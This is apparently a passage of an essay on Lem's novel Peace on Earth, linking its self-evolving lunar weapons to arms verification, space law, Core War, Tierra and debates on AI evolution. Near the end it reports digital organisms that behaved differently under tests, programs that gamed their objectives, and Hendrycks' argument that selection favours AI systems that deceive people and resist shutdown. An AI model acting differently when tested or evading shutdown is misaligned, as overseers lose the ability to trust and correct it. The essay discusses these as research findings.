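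Newspapers demand that someone bomb the Moon as a precaution, but the Earth would first have to build hydrogen bombs again. A movement called the lunarians wants to negotiate instead, although the director objects that nobody knows with whom. Professor Lax-Gugliborc, who designs remotes (the robot bodies that people operate from a distance), thinks certain governments may be spreading the fear deliberately, because a frightened public would let them inspect the Moon and find out who was winning.

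### Inspectors who shoot first

Eventually the Agency gets permission to investigate. Its probes land exactly on target but never send back a picture, so it sends pilots into lunar orbit to operate remote-controlled robots on the surface. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel from the Earth to the Moon and back (Lem says three), which is far too long for a robot under attack. From 1,000 miles above the surface, the delay is about a hundredth of a second.

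Two pilots lose their remotes almost at once but return safely. One says that an enormous robot appeared on an empty plain and opened fire. The other, operating two remotes, saw two squat, humpbacked robots appear suddenly. But a cloud of fly-sized cameras recorded only the two remotes shooting at nothing and then exploding. The laser beams that destroyed the remotes came a ten-millionth of a second after the remotes' own beams.

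Tichy finds the explanation because his remote is unarmed. It lands opposite a figure that copies everything it does, and when he reaches out, his hand goes through it. The machines have put up a sort of invisible mirror. The earlier remotes fired at distorted images of themselves, and the mirror sent their beams back. Lem's timing is about right, since light travels 30 metres in a ten-millionth of a second, which would put the mirror 15 metres away.

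So no robot had attacked the pilots' remotes. The armed inspectors had damaged themselves, and that damage was the Agency's best evidence that the Moon was hostile.

The next trap targets Tichy's credibility. A naked blonde woman carrying flowers strolls across the crater just as the flying cameras melt. Tichy reasons that if he reports her, his controllers will decide he has gone mad and ignore whatever else he tells them. He throws a stone, which passes through her, and she vanishes. He says nothing about her to Earth.

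Later in the mission Tichy uses a remote that can change its shape, at one point into a dachshund. Robin Murphy, the rescue-robot researcher, doubts in her Robohub review that anyone could steer it so easily. A dog's joints move differently from a person's, and the operator would have to interpret a view from near the ground. Operators tire quickly even with humanlike robots, which in one American competition often needed several people each. She thinks Tichy would need a program to translate his intentions into a dog's movements, and how to build one is still an open research question.

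Lem knew about part of this problem. Earlier in the novel, Tichy learns at the factory that remotes become harder to control the less they resemble people. A tail would help a remote to work at great heights, but a human operator has nothing to move it with. Lem seems to have dropped this concern by the time he gets to the dachshund.

### The witness who cannot report

Tichy lands in person, against orders, when one of his remotes gets into trouble. On the way back to his ship he steps behind a boulder to urinate, and an experimental weapon cuts the connection between the halves of his brain. He later learns that the weapon was meant to disable armies of human soldiers.

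The connection is the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres that surgeons sometimes cut to treat severe epilepsy. If researchers then show a picture only to the right half of the brain, the patient may say he saw nothing, because speech usually depends on the left half. His left hand can still pick out the matching object. Lem adds that the injury erases recent memories, although real patients do not usually lose weeks of memory this way.

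The half of Tichy's brain that can speak remembers almost nothing of his seven weeks on the Moon. The other half may remember everything, but it cannot speak. It controls the left side of his body, and it kicks people, pinches strangers and once tells him in sign language that he is an asshole. Any knowledge it has of the lunar weapons is as inaccessible as the weapons themselves, so everyone now wants to examine Tichy.

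Tichy's doctor points out that a court could order an examination only if the right half of Tichy's brain could answer questions, but nobody can find that out without examining him. Tichy cannot end the matter by swearing that the right half knows nothing, because no one would believe him. A government trying to prove that it has no secret weapons has much the same problem.

Tichy had also worked out before the launch that the easiest way to keep his findings secret would be to kill him after he reported them. One of the Agency's mathematicians blames the computer, whose calculation had left out ethics. Culture.pl suggests that the injury is probably the only thing keeping Tichy alive.

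The Agency needs a report that will reassure everyone without revealing who is ahead. Professor Lax-Gugliborc thinks this is hopeless. He expects Tichy to return either with nothing or with news "more destructive than the atom bomb", so he offers to help Tichy fail.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to do something similar with nuclear warheads. An inspector wants to know that a warhead is real, while its owner wants to keep the design secret. The owner secretly loads each set of neutron detectors with starting counts, chosen so that every detector will show the same total after neutrons pass through a genuine warhead. If the totals match, the inspector learns that the warhead is genuine but nothing about how it works. To prevent cheating, the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the warhead being inspected and which to use on another that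 both sides already accept as real.

The method requires a genuine warhead as a reference, and nobody could supply such a reference for weapons that have been changing by themselves on the Moon.

### What the law allows on the Moon

The Geneva Agreement would break real space law. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had 114 member countries in 2021, according to *The Legality of Defending National Activities on the Moon* (Giannoni-Crystal, 2025). The treaty reserves the Moon for peaceful purposes and forbids military bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests of any kind there. It also prohibits countries from claiming lunar territory and from putting nuclear weapons in orbit or on the Moon.

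The treaty also takes the opposite approach to secrecy. Lem's agreement fails if anybody looks at what is happening on the Moon, but the treaty requires its members to open their lunar stations to one another's representatives, provided that the visitors give reasonable notice and allow visits in return. No country has used this right yet, because none has a station on the Moon.

China and Russia plan a station near the Moon's south pole in the 2030s, and the American Artemis programme also aims at a lasting presence. Giannoni-Crystal expects conflicts because there are few of the most useful sites. She argues that countries may lawfully use armed force to defend their activities on the Moon, within limits set by the treaty. She also reads the ban on bases as not applying to orbits around the Moon. If governments accept her reading, a country could keep weapons in lunar orbit without having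 a military base on the surface.

The treaty permits any equipment necessary for peaceful exploration, which may be hard to tell from a weapon. A robot that digs for ice could also dig up a rival's cables. A visitor to a lunar station could photograph the robot, but its possible uses would depend partly on its software, which a photograph would not show. In the novel, Lem's lunar factories grew out of machines for exploring the solar system, and some people wanted to keep them for mining. Any country could also leave the treaty with a year's notice.

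### The drone in Libya

Inspectors on Earth have the same problem with autonomous weapons, because a weapon that chooses its own targets can look exactly like one that a person controls. The best-known dispute is about the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and dives onto its target.

In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported on the previous year's fighting in Libya, where forces of the Tripoli government had chased the retreating troops of a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted these troops down. It said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator. After *New Scientist* reported the passage that May, news outlets around the world suggested that a robot had killed people on its own for the first time.

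The panel did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or explain how it knew what mode the drones were in. The "or" in its report also left unclear whether the autonomous weapons or ordinary drones had done the hunting. The manufacturer, STM, replied that a Kargu attacks only when an operator presses a button, although it had advertised both autonomous and manual operation.

More wreckage would probably not have settled the matter. A camera and a computer chip show what a drone might have been able to do. The software, if it survived, might show that the drone could choose its own targets, but not that it did so that day. Even proof that the radio link was dead would not settle it, since a pilot can mark a target before losing contact, as Ukrainian pilots now do routinely. The claim that Ukrainian drones attacked Russian soldiers without an operator in 2024 became public only because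 the head of the company that made the drones talked about it.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial solution in 2013. An army would record the operator's commands for every attack and send an international body a short code computed from each record. Nobody could reconstruct the record from the code, so sending it wouldn't reveal military secrets. If someone later questioned an attack, the army would have to produce the record, and an altered record would no longer match the code.

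The scheme would catch an army that rewrote its records afterwards, but not one that left out an attack nobody else had noticed. It also couldn't show whether the operator had thought about the target or just pressed the button every time the machine prompted them. I think it would still be worth having, because an army would have to start lying before it knew which attacks anyone would question.

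### Who can stop the race

Arms races can slow down when parliaments refuse to fund them, engineers miss deadlines or, occasionally, a government changes its mind. South Africa, for example, built six nuclear weapons and had dismantled them by the early 1990s. Stopping requires someone who sees a reason to stop and has the power to act on it.

In *Peace on Earth*, governments went to Geneva because they could no longer afford the arms race. The agreement makes weapons free, which removes the only pressure that had worked. A government that wanted to end its own programme could not enter its sector of the Moon and would not know what to switch off there.

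People also speed up arms races. Companies want contracts, generals want to be first, and newspapers exaggerate the enemy's lead. Lem blames fear above all. His machines are not afraid of falling behind, but they keep competing because they are programmed to.

The agreement disarms Earth while it lasts, which is more than decades of talks had achieved. Tichy thinks the governments should have disarmed without involving the Moon, but by then nobody believed in disarmament talks enough to suggest this. The arms race therefore continues on the Moon, where nobody can call it off and only the two surveillance belts restrain it. Their designers meant them to stay the same for a hundred years, but the weapons they guard keep changing.

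## Weapons that redesign themselves

The weapons on Lem's Moon keep changing because their programmers copied evolution from nature. In 1970, the American biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution: individuals must differ (variation), offspring must resemble their parents (inheritance), and some variants must leave more offspring than others (selection). Living things meet these conditions, and computer programs and machines that build other machines can too.

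Variation, selection and inheritance all appear in "The Upside-Down Evolution". People design the first microarmies, but later, Lem writes, "construction battalions" of nonliving microdesigners take over. They vary the designs, select among them through combat tests, and mass-produce the winners, so every copy inherits a winning design. This is closer to engineering than to evolution in nature, where mutations arise whether or not they help. Lem doesn't say whether the microdesigners themselves evolve. If they don't, whoever programmed them has at least decided what counts as a good soldier.

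In *Peace on Earth*, each country's sector of the Moon has two simulators. One designs a weapon and the other looks for its weakness, which forces the first to design something better. The Lunar Agency's director compares the pair to a computer playing chess against itself, except that the pieces, the moves and the board can all change. Factories build the designs that survive, and these weapons then fight one another inside the sector.

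The programmers had to decide beforehand when the simulators should stop and production should start. A country that waited longer would get better weapons but would have none in the meantime. The director calls this trade-off the coefficient of risk. Once production began, people had no further say, and a weapon only had to survive the other machines around it.

### The end of the lunar arms race

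The programs contained locks to stop the sectors from attacking one another. In the Japanese sector, Tichy discovers that the locks have failed. His remote passes a series of warning signs and finds a computer several storeys high that something has torn apart from below. A huge man-shaped robot is asleep in the wreckage. When Tichy wakes it, it reports that it has taken the enemy position "for the fatherland". The robot, whose head turns out to be empty, then mistakes him for a Japanese spy, shoots at him from its fingertips and burns to ashes, still shouting its slogan.

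Nobody on Earth can establish who started the fighting. A consultant to the Agency tells Tichy that only the original programmers could tell whether a program had drifted away from its safeguards on its own or because they had secretly designed it to.

Professor Lax-Gugliborc, who designs the remotes, works out what happened next. Tiny self-copying structures arose in the rubble of the computers, and some of them drew energy from the sun. Most varieties died out, but others began to work together, and some joined into larger bodies. The surviving military programs attacked them, which left only the resistant ones to multiply, as happens when bacteria are treated with antibiotics. Eventually these "selenocytes" turned from defence to attack and destroyed the remaining lunar weapons.

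They look like a fine dust, made of silicon compounds with a little selenium. Silicon suits the setting, since it makes up about a fifth of lunar soil. Selenium is very scarce there, and Lem probably chose it because it is named after the Moon.

In his earlier novel *The Invincible*, Lem introduced the word "necroevolution" for the evolution of non-living matter. In *Peace on Earth*, Kramer, an intelligence agent posing as a patient in Tichy's asylum, instead uses "orthogenesis", an odd choice because it names a discredited theory that evolution follows a built-in direction. When Tichy asks what purpose the process on the Moon serves, the other half of his brain gives a better answer: "To no end. Like life on Earth."

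### Nobody to kill

Governments wanted weapons that would protect them and defeat their enemies, but selection on the Moon favored whatever lasted longest among other machines. The robot in the ruins destroyed itself because it was still loyal to its country. The dust, which has no allegiance, outlasted every weapon that served a country.

On an empty Moon, the ability to kill people is useless too. According to the fan-written wiki TV Tropes, designs for killing or disabling humans were soon sidelined for lack of targets. Lax-Gugliborc's account in the novel doesn't go that far. He and Tichy agree only that the weapons divided into those for living opponents and those for nonliving ones. If Tichy is right about what cut his brain in half, at least one weapon against people still worked when he arrived.

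They could have become rare quickly, though. Suppose that half the weapons in a sector carry equipment for killing people, and that the cost of this equipment gives them a relative fitness of 0.8. This means that they leave 80 copies for every 100 that the other weapons leave. The ratio of the two types starts at 1 and shrinks by a fifth each generation, so after ten generations the share that can kill people is

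0.8¹⁰ / (1 + 0.8¹⁰) = 0.107 / 1.107 ≈ 10 percent.

After 31 generations, fewer than one in a thousand machines have the equipment. No machine has to decide to spare people for this to happen. If people landed and the equipment became an advantage of the same size, its share would grow from 10 percent back to half in ten generations.

The same arithmetic applies to the locks. Suppose that one design in a thousand lacks the lock against attacking other sectors, and that the lock makes its carriers 1 percent less fit. Designs without it would make up half the population after about 690 generations, or 29 days at one simulated generation an hour. Programmers could prevent this by keeping the lock in a part of the machine that cannot change, as long as the other parts never evolved a way around it.

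In Philip K. Dick's story "Second Variety" (1953), the weapons that redesign themselves target people. Automated American factories build "claws", small robots with whirling blades, to fight the Soviet army in the ruins of a nuclear war. The factories also design new models without anyone's knowledge. Soldiers discover that some claws now look like a wounded soldier or a little boy with a teddy bear, so that people will let them into their bunkers. An American officer tries to find out what the second variety looks like. He tells Tasso, a young woman who turns out to be the second variety, how to reach a secret base on the Moon.

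In her Robohub review, the rescue-robot researcher Robin Murphy calls Lem's novel a longer, more detailed and better version of Dick's story, but notes that Lem had a radically different idea of how military robots would develop. The difference makes sense because the machines have different enemies. Dick's robots hunt people, so the successful ones resemble people, while Lem's fight only other machines and would gain nothing from looking human.

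At the end of Dick's story, the officer's one consolation is that the claws have already begun to design weapons against one another. Tasso had destroyed another robot with a bomb made specifically for that purpose. Lem's lunar war begins at roughly this stage.

### Peace by accident

Tichy finds the dust on his spacesuit after landing on the Moon and brings some of it home. Scientists study it, but it escapes from their laboratories and spreads around the world. It lies dormant until there is enough of it, then begins to destroy programs and data everywhere at once. Satellites fail first. Telephones, banks and new cars stop working. An old helicopter brings Kramer the news because the newer models won't start.

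The delay has a real counterpart in some bacteria, which release a chemical signal and change their behaviour only when it is strong enough to show that many others are nearby. Lem's numbers are harder to believe. On the evening before the collapse, Lax-Gugliborc puts the particles at a few trillion. Three trillion, spread evenly, would be one for every 170 square metres of the Earth's surface. To reach a thousand per square metre by morning, they would have to double about every forty minutes, even though they live on sunlight and half the planet is dark at any time.

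The Geneva Agreement was supposed to bring peace on earth by keeping weapons away from people. Peace comes instead because the descendants of those weapons return to Earth and disable everything more complicated than a pistol. Kramer suggests the Latin name *Virus lunaris pacemfaciens*, or "peacemaking lunar virus". The title is ironic because the arms race disarms the world, although nobody planned it and the dust has no concept of peace.

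Living things survive the dust because it never encountered any on the Moon. Kramer thinks it would otherwise have killed everything from people to grass. He first says that nobody has been hurt, then admits there must have been many accidents. He doesn't list them, but some probably happened in hospitals and on airliners, which also depended on computers.

He does not expect the peace to last, either. The dust has left the hardware intact, so he expects the experts to find an antidote within six months to a year. Then the arms industry will go back to its old blueprints and start again. Until then, the poorest countries have the advantage because they still own rifles that work without a computer.

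Jerzy Jarzębski, who wrote the novel's afterword, compares this ending with others in which Lem destroys information. One is in "Professor A. Dońda", another story told by Tichy, where the world's computers store so much information that it collapses into matter and vanishes. Culture.pl similarly connects the ending to *The Invincible* and *Memoirs Found in a Bathtub*, where a bacterium destroys paper and everything written on it.

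"Professor A. Dońda" is the closest match, because civilisation again loses its records and has to manage without them. The loss of paper in *Memoirs* comes in the introduction and explains why a manuscript from the past is so valuable. In *The Invincible* the crew of one ship lose their memories, while civilisation elsewhere carries on. The stories share Lem's interest in how much people depend on a store of knowledge that something mindless could erase. In *Peace on Earth* Tichy also suffers a smaller version of the disaster, coming home unable to reach whatever the silent half of his brain remembers. Jarzębski called his afterword "Planetary Callotomy", after the operation that separates the halves of the brain.

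### Core War and Tierra

Kramer compares the dust to Core War, the game of battling programs that Lem read about after he had thought of his ending. The Canadian computer scientist A. K. Dewdney introduced it in *Scientific American* in May 1984. Lem's text bears the same date, so he presumably added the reference to the game later. Programmers at Bell Labs invented Darwin, another game Kramer names, in 1961, although he says that such games began in the 1980s.

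In Core War, two programs share a computer's memory and take turns carrying out one instruction. A program loses when it reaches an instruction that it can't carry out. One of Dewdney's examples, Dwarf, overwrites every fifth place in memory with data that will stop an opponent. Another, Imp, is a single instruction that copies itself into the next place, so it crawls through memory for ever. If Imp crawls over an opponent, the opponent starts running Imp's code and becomes a second Imp.

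The game had selection, since players kept the programs that won, but the programs did not evolve by themselves because people wrote the new ones.

Tom Ray, an American rainforest ecologist, built a world where programs could evolve without further help. He called it Tierra and described it in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Ray wrote one ancestor program, 80 instructions long, that could only copy itself. The computer occasionally made errors in the copies, and when memory filled up, it removed the oldest programs and those that made the most mistakes.

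Parasites soon appeared. One was only 45 instructions long because it had lost its copying instructions and used a neighbour's instead. Some hosts then evolved resistance, and others evolved to take over a parasite's computing time and use it to copy themselves. The shortest program that could still reproduce without help had 22 instructions. If copying time is proportional to length, it can copy itself about 3.6 times as fast as its ancestor.

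The success of short programs in Tierra fits Kramer's explanation that victory in the lunar war went to "the side that packed the most punch in the least space". But short programs succeeded because Ray usually gave every program the same amount of computing time. When he gave longer programs more time, length was no longer a disadvantage, and some programs grew. Lem's upside-down evolution therefore depends on conditions that favour small things, such as a shortage of materials. Tichy mentions that the Moon has no rich deposits of metal.

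Tierra also shows that a parasite's need for hosts usually restrains it. Ray let programs use one another's instructions but not overwrite them, and a parasite without hosts could not reproduce. Lem's dust gets its energy from the sun, so it can erase every program on Earth and survive.

### Playing dead

Researchers who evolve programs often get results they did not intend. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues, collects dozens of such stories from the field's first decades. In one, programs played noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. A winning program made moves so far away that its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent the board, and crashed. In another, programmers trying to repair a faulty sorting program rewarded versions whose output contained nothing out of order, and one version met this requirement by returning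 an empty list.

The story closest to Lem's comes from Charles Ofria, who studies digital organisms in a system called Avida. He wanted to block mutations that made the organisms reproduce faster. Whenever a mutation appeared, he tested the mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms got faster anyway. They had evolved not to reproduce under the test conditions, so they passed. Ofria then made the test resemble their normal environment. Some organisms began to use their fast method only some of the time, at random, which gave them a fair chance of passing.

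None of these organisms understood that it was in a test. Ofria had removed every mutant that looked fast in the test, so the only fast mutants left were those that didn't look fast there. Inspectors visiting Lem's Moon might have the same problem. If they destroyed the weapons that looked dangerous on each visit, the weapons left after many visits would be those that looked harmless to them.

The surprises in these experiments are good evidence that a poorly chosen test rewards the wrong thing, but they are weak evidence that machines could turn into dust. The programs ran in simple simulated worlds where copying took almost no resources and a generation could pass in moments. A machine that copies itself on the Moon would need to mine and refine materials and assemble its parts, which no existing weapon can do.

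### Language models play Core War

In the January 2026 paper *Digital Red Queen*, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues from MIT and the Japanese company Sakana AI used a small OpenAI language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and modify Core War programs. The title refers to Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Biologists use her name to describe species that must keep adapting because their rivals do.

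In each round of the experiment, the model produced many variants of a program, and the computer tested how well they fought. The method kept good programs of several types, sorted by how much memory they used and how many processes they started, so that one early success did not replace all the others. The best program of the round joined the list of opponents, and the next round's program had to beat every program on the list. The researchers then tested the evolved programs against human-written ones that had played no part in their evolution.

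Over many rounds the programs generally got better against these unfamiliar opponents. Programs evolved against one fixed opponent tended to get good at beating it but were often poor against others. Fighting a growing list of predecessors seems to have prevented this. Including more predecessors also reduced the tendency to go in circles, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

*Digital Red Queen* gives some support to a doubtful step in Lem's plot. Each sector of his Moon trains its weapons against themselves, and the dust adapts to lunar programs, so it isn't obvious why the dust should work on Earth. Kramer says the lunar programs had the best protection, so the ones on Earth were easy to defeat. In the paper, programs trained in a closed series of fights also did well against programs they hadn't faced before. But all of them used the same instructions in the same game. A Core War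 champion can't attack a bank's computers, and Lem's dust would have to cope with thousands of different machines.

The researchers also repeated the experiment many times from different starting points, and the programs became more alike in which human-written opponents they could beat, although their code remained different. In the novel, by contrast, the Lunar Agency's identical computers each developed different weapons. The doctrine of ignorance would be weaker if weapons behaved like the Core War programs, because a country could run its own simulation to learn roughly what its rivals' weapons could do, even if it could not predict how they were built.

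Ray's mutations in Tierra were random errors, whereas the language model had learned from human writing, including code, and could propose sensible changes. The model is closer to the microdesigners in Lem's review. The researchers still chose the game, decided what counted as winning and could stop the computer.

### Who does the selecting?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolution will shape AI outside such experiments too. AI systems differ, developers base new ones on old ones, and people copy and use some far more than others, so Lewontin's conditions hold. Hendrycks argues that companies and armies that give their systems more independence will tend to beat more cautious rivals. He expects this competition to favour systems that gain influence, deceive people when that helps them and are difficult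 to switch off. He calls such traits selfish in the biological sense, meaning that they help a system spread at the expense of others, even if the system doesn't want anything.

As in Lem's history, no individual has to choose the outcome. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose its customers. AI can also change much faster than people, since developers can release several versions a year, while a human generation takes more than twenty years.

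Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that the development of AI is more like breeding dogs than like evolution in the wild. Developers choose which systems to keep, and they can keep the obedient ones. Competition between breeders doesn't by itself produce vicious dogs, since most customers don't want them. Selection for tameness can also work quickly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding fur-farm foxes, using only the tamest as parents. By the tenth generation, 18 percent of the pups were eager for human company and whimpered for attention.

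Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point, that AI systems could become dangerous in the way he describes if they began to reproduce and compete without human supervision. This is what happens on Lem's Moon. The governments chose the starting programs, as a breeder chooses the first pair of dogs, and then agreed never to look at what developed from them.

The reply is convincing as long as people can see the trait they are selecting for. Belyaev could put his hand into a cage and find out whether the fox would bite. Ofria thought he was selecting for slow reproduction, but he was selecting for slow reproduction during tests. A developer who keeps the AI system with the best safety scores may likewise be selecting for safe behavior during tests. Customers can also want the wrong trait, as when an army wants a vicious dog.

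Today's weapons are clearly bred. A drone cannot build another drone, so a design spreads only if somebody pays for it. In Ukraine, units earn points for hits that officials confirm on video, and they can spend the points on more drones. Models that hit their targets therefore tend to sell. This selection may favour successes that a camera can record over those it can't, such as deterring the enemy from using a road. But officials set the points and can change them next month, whereas nobody could change what selection favoured on Lem's Moon.
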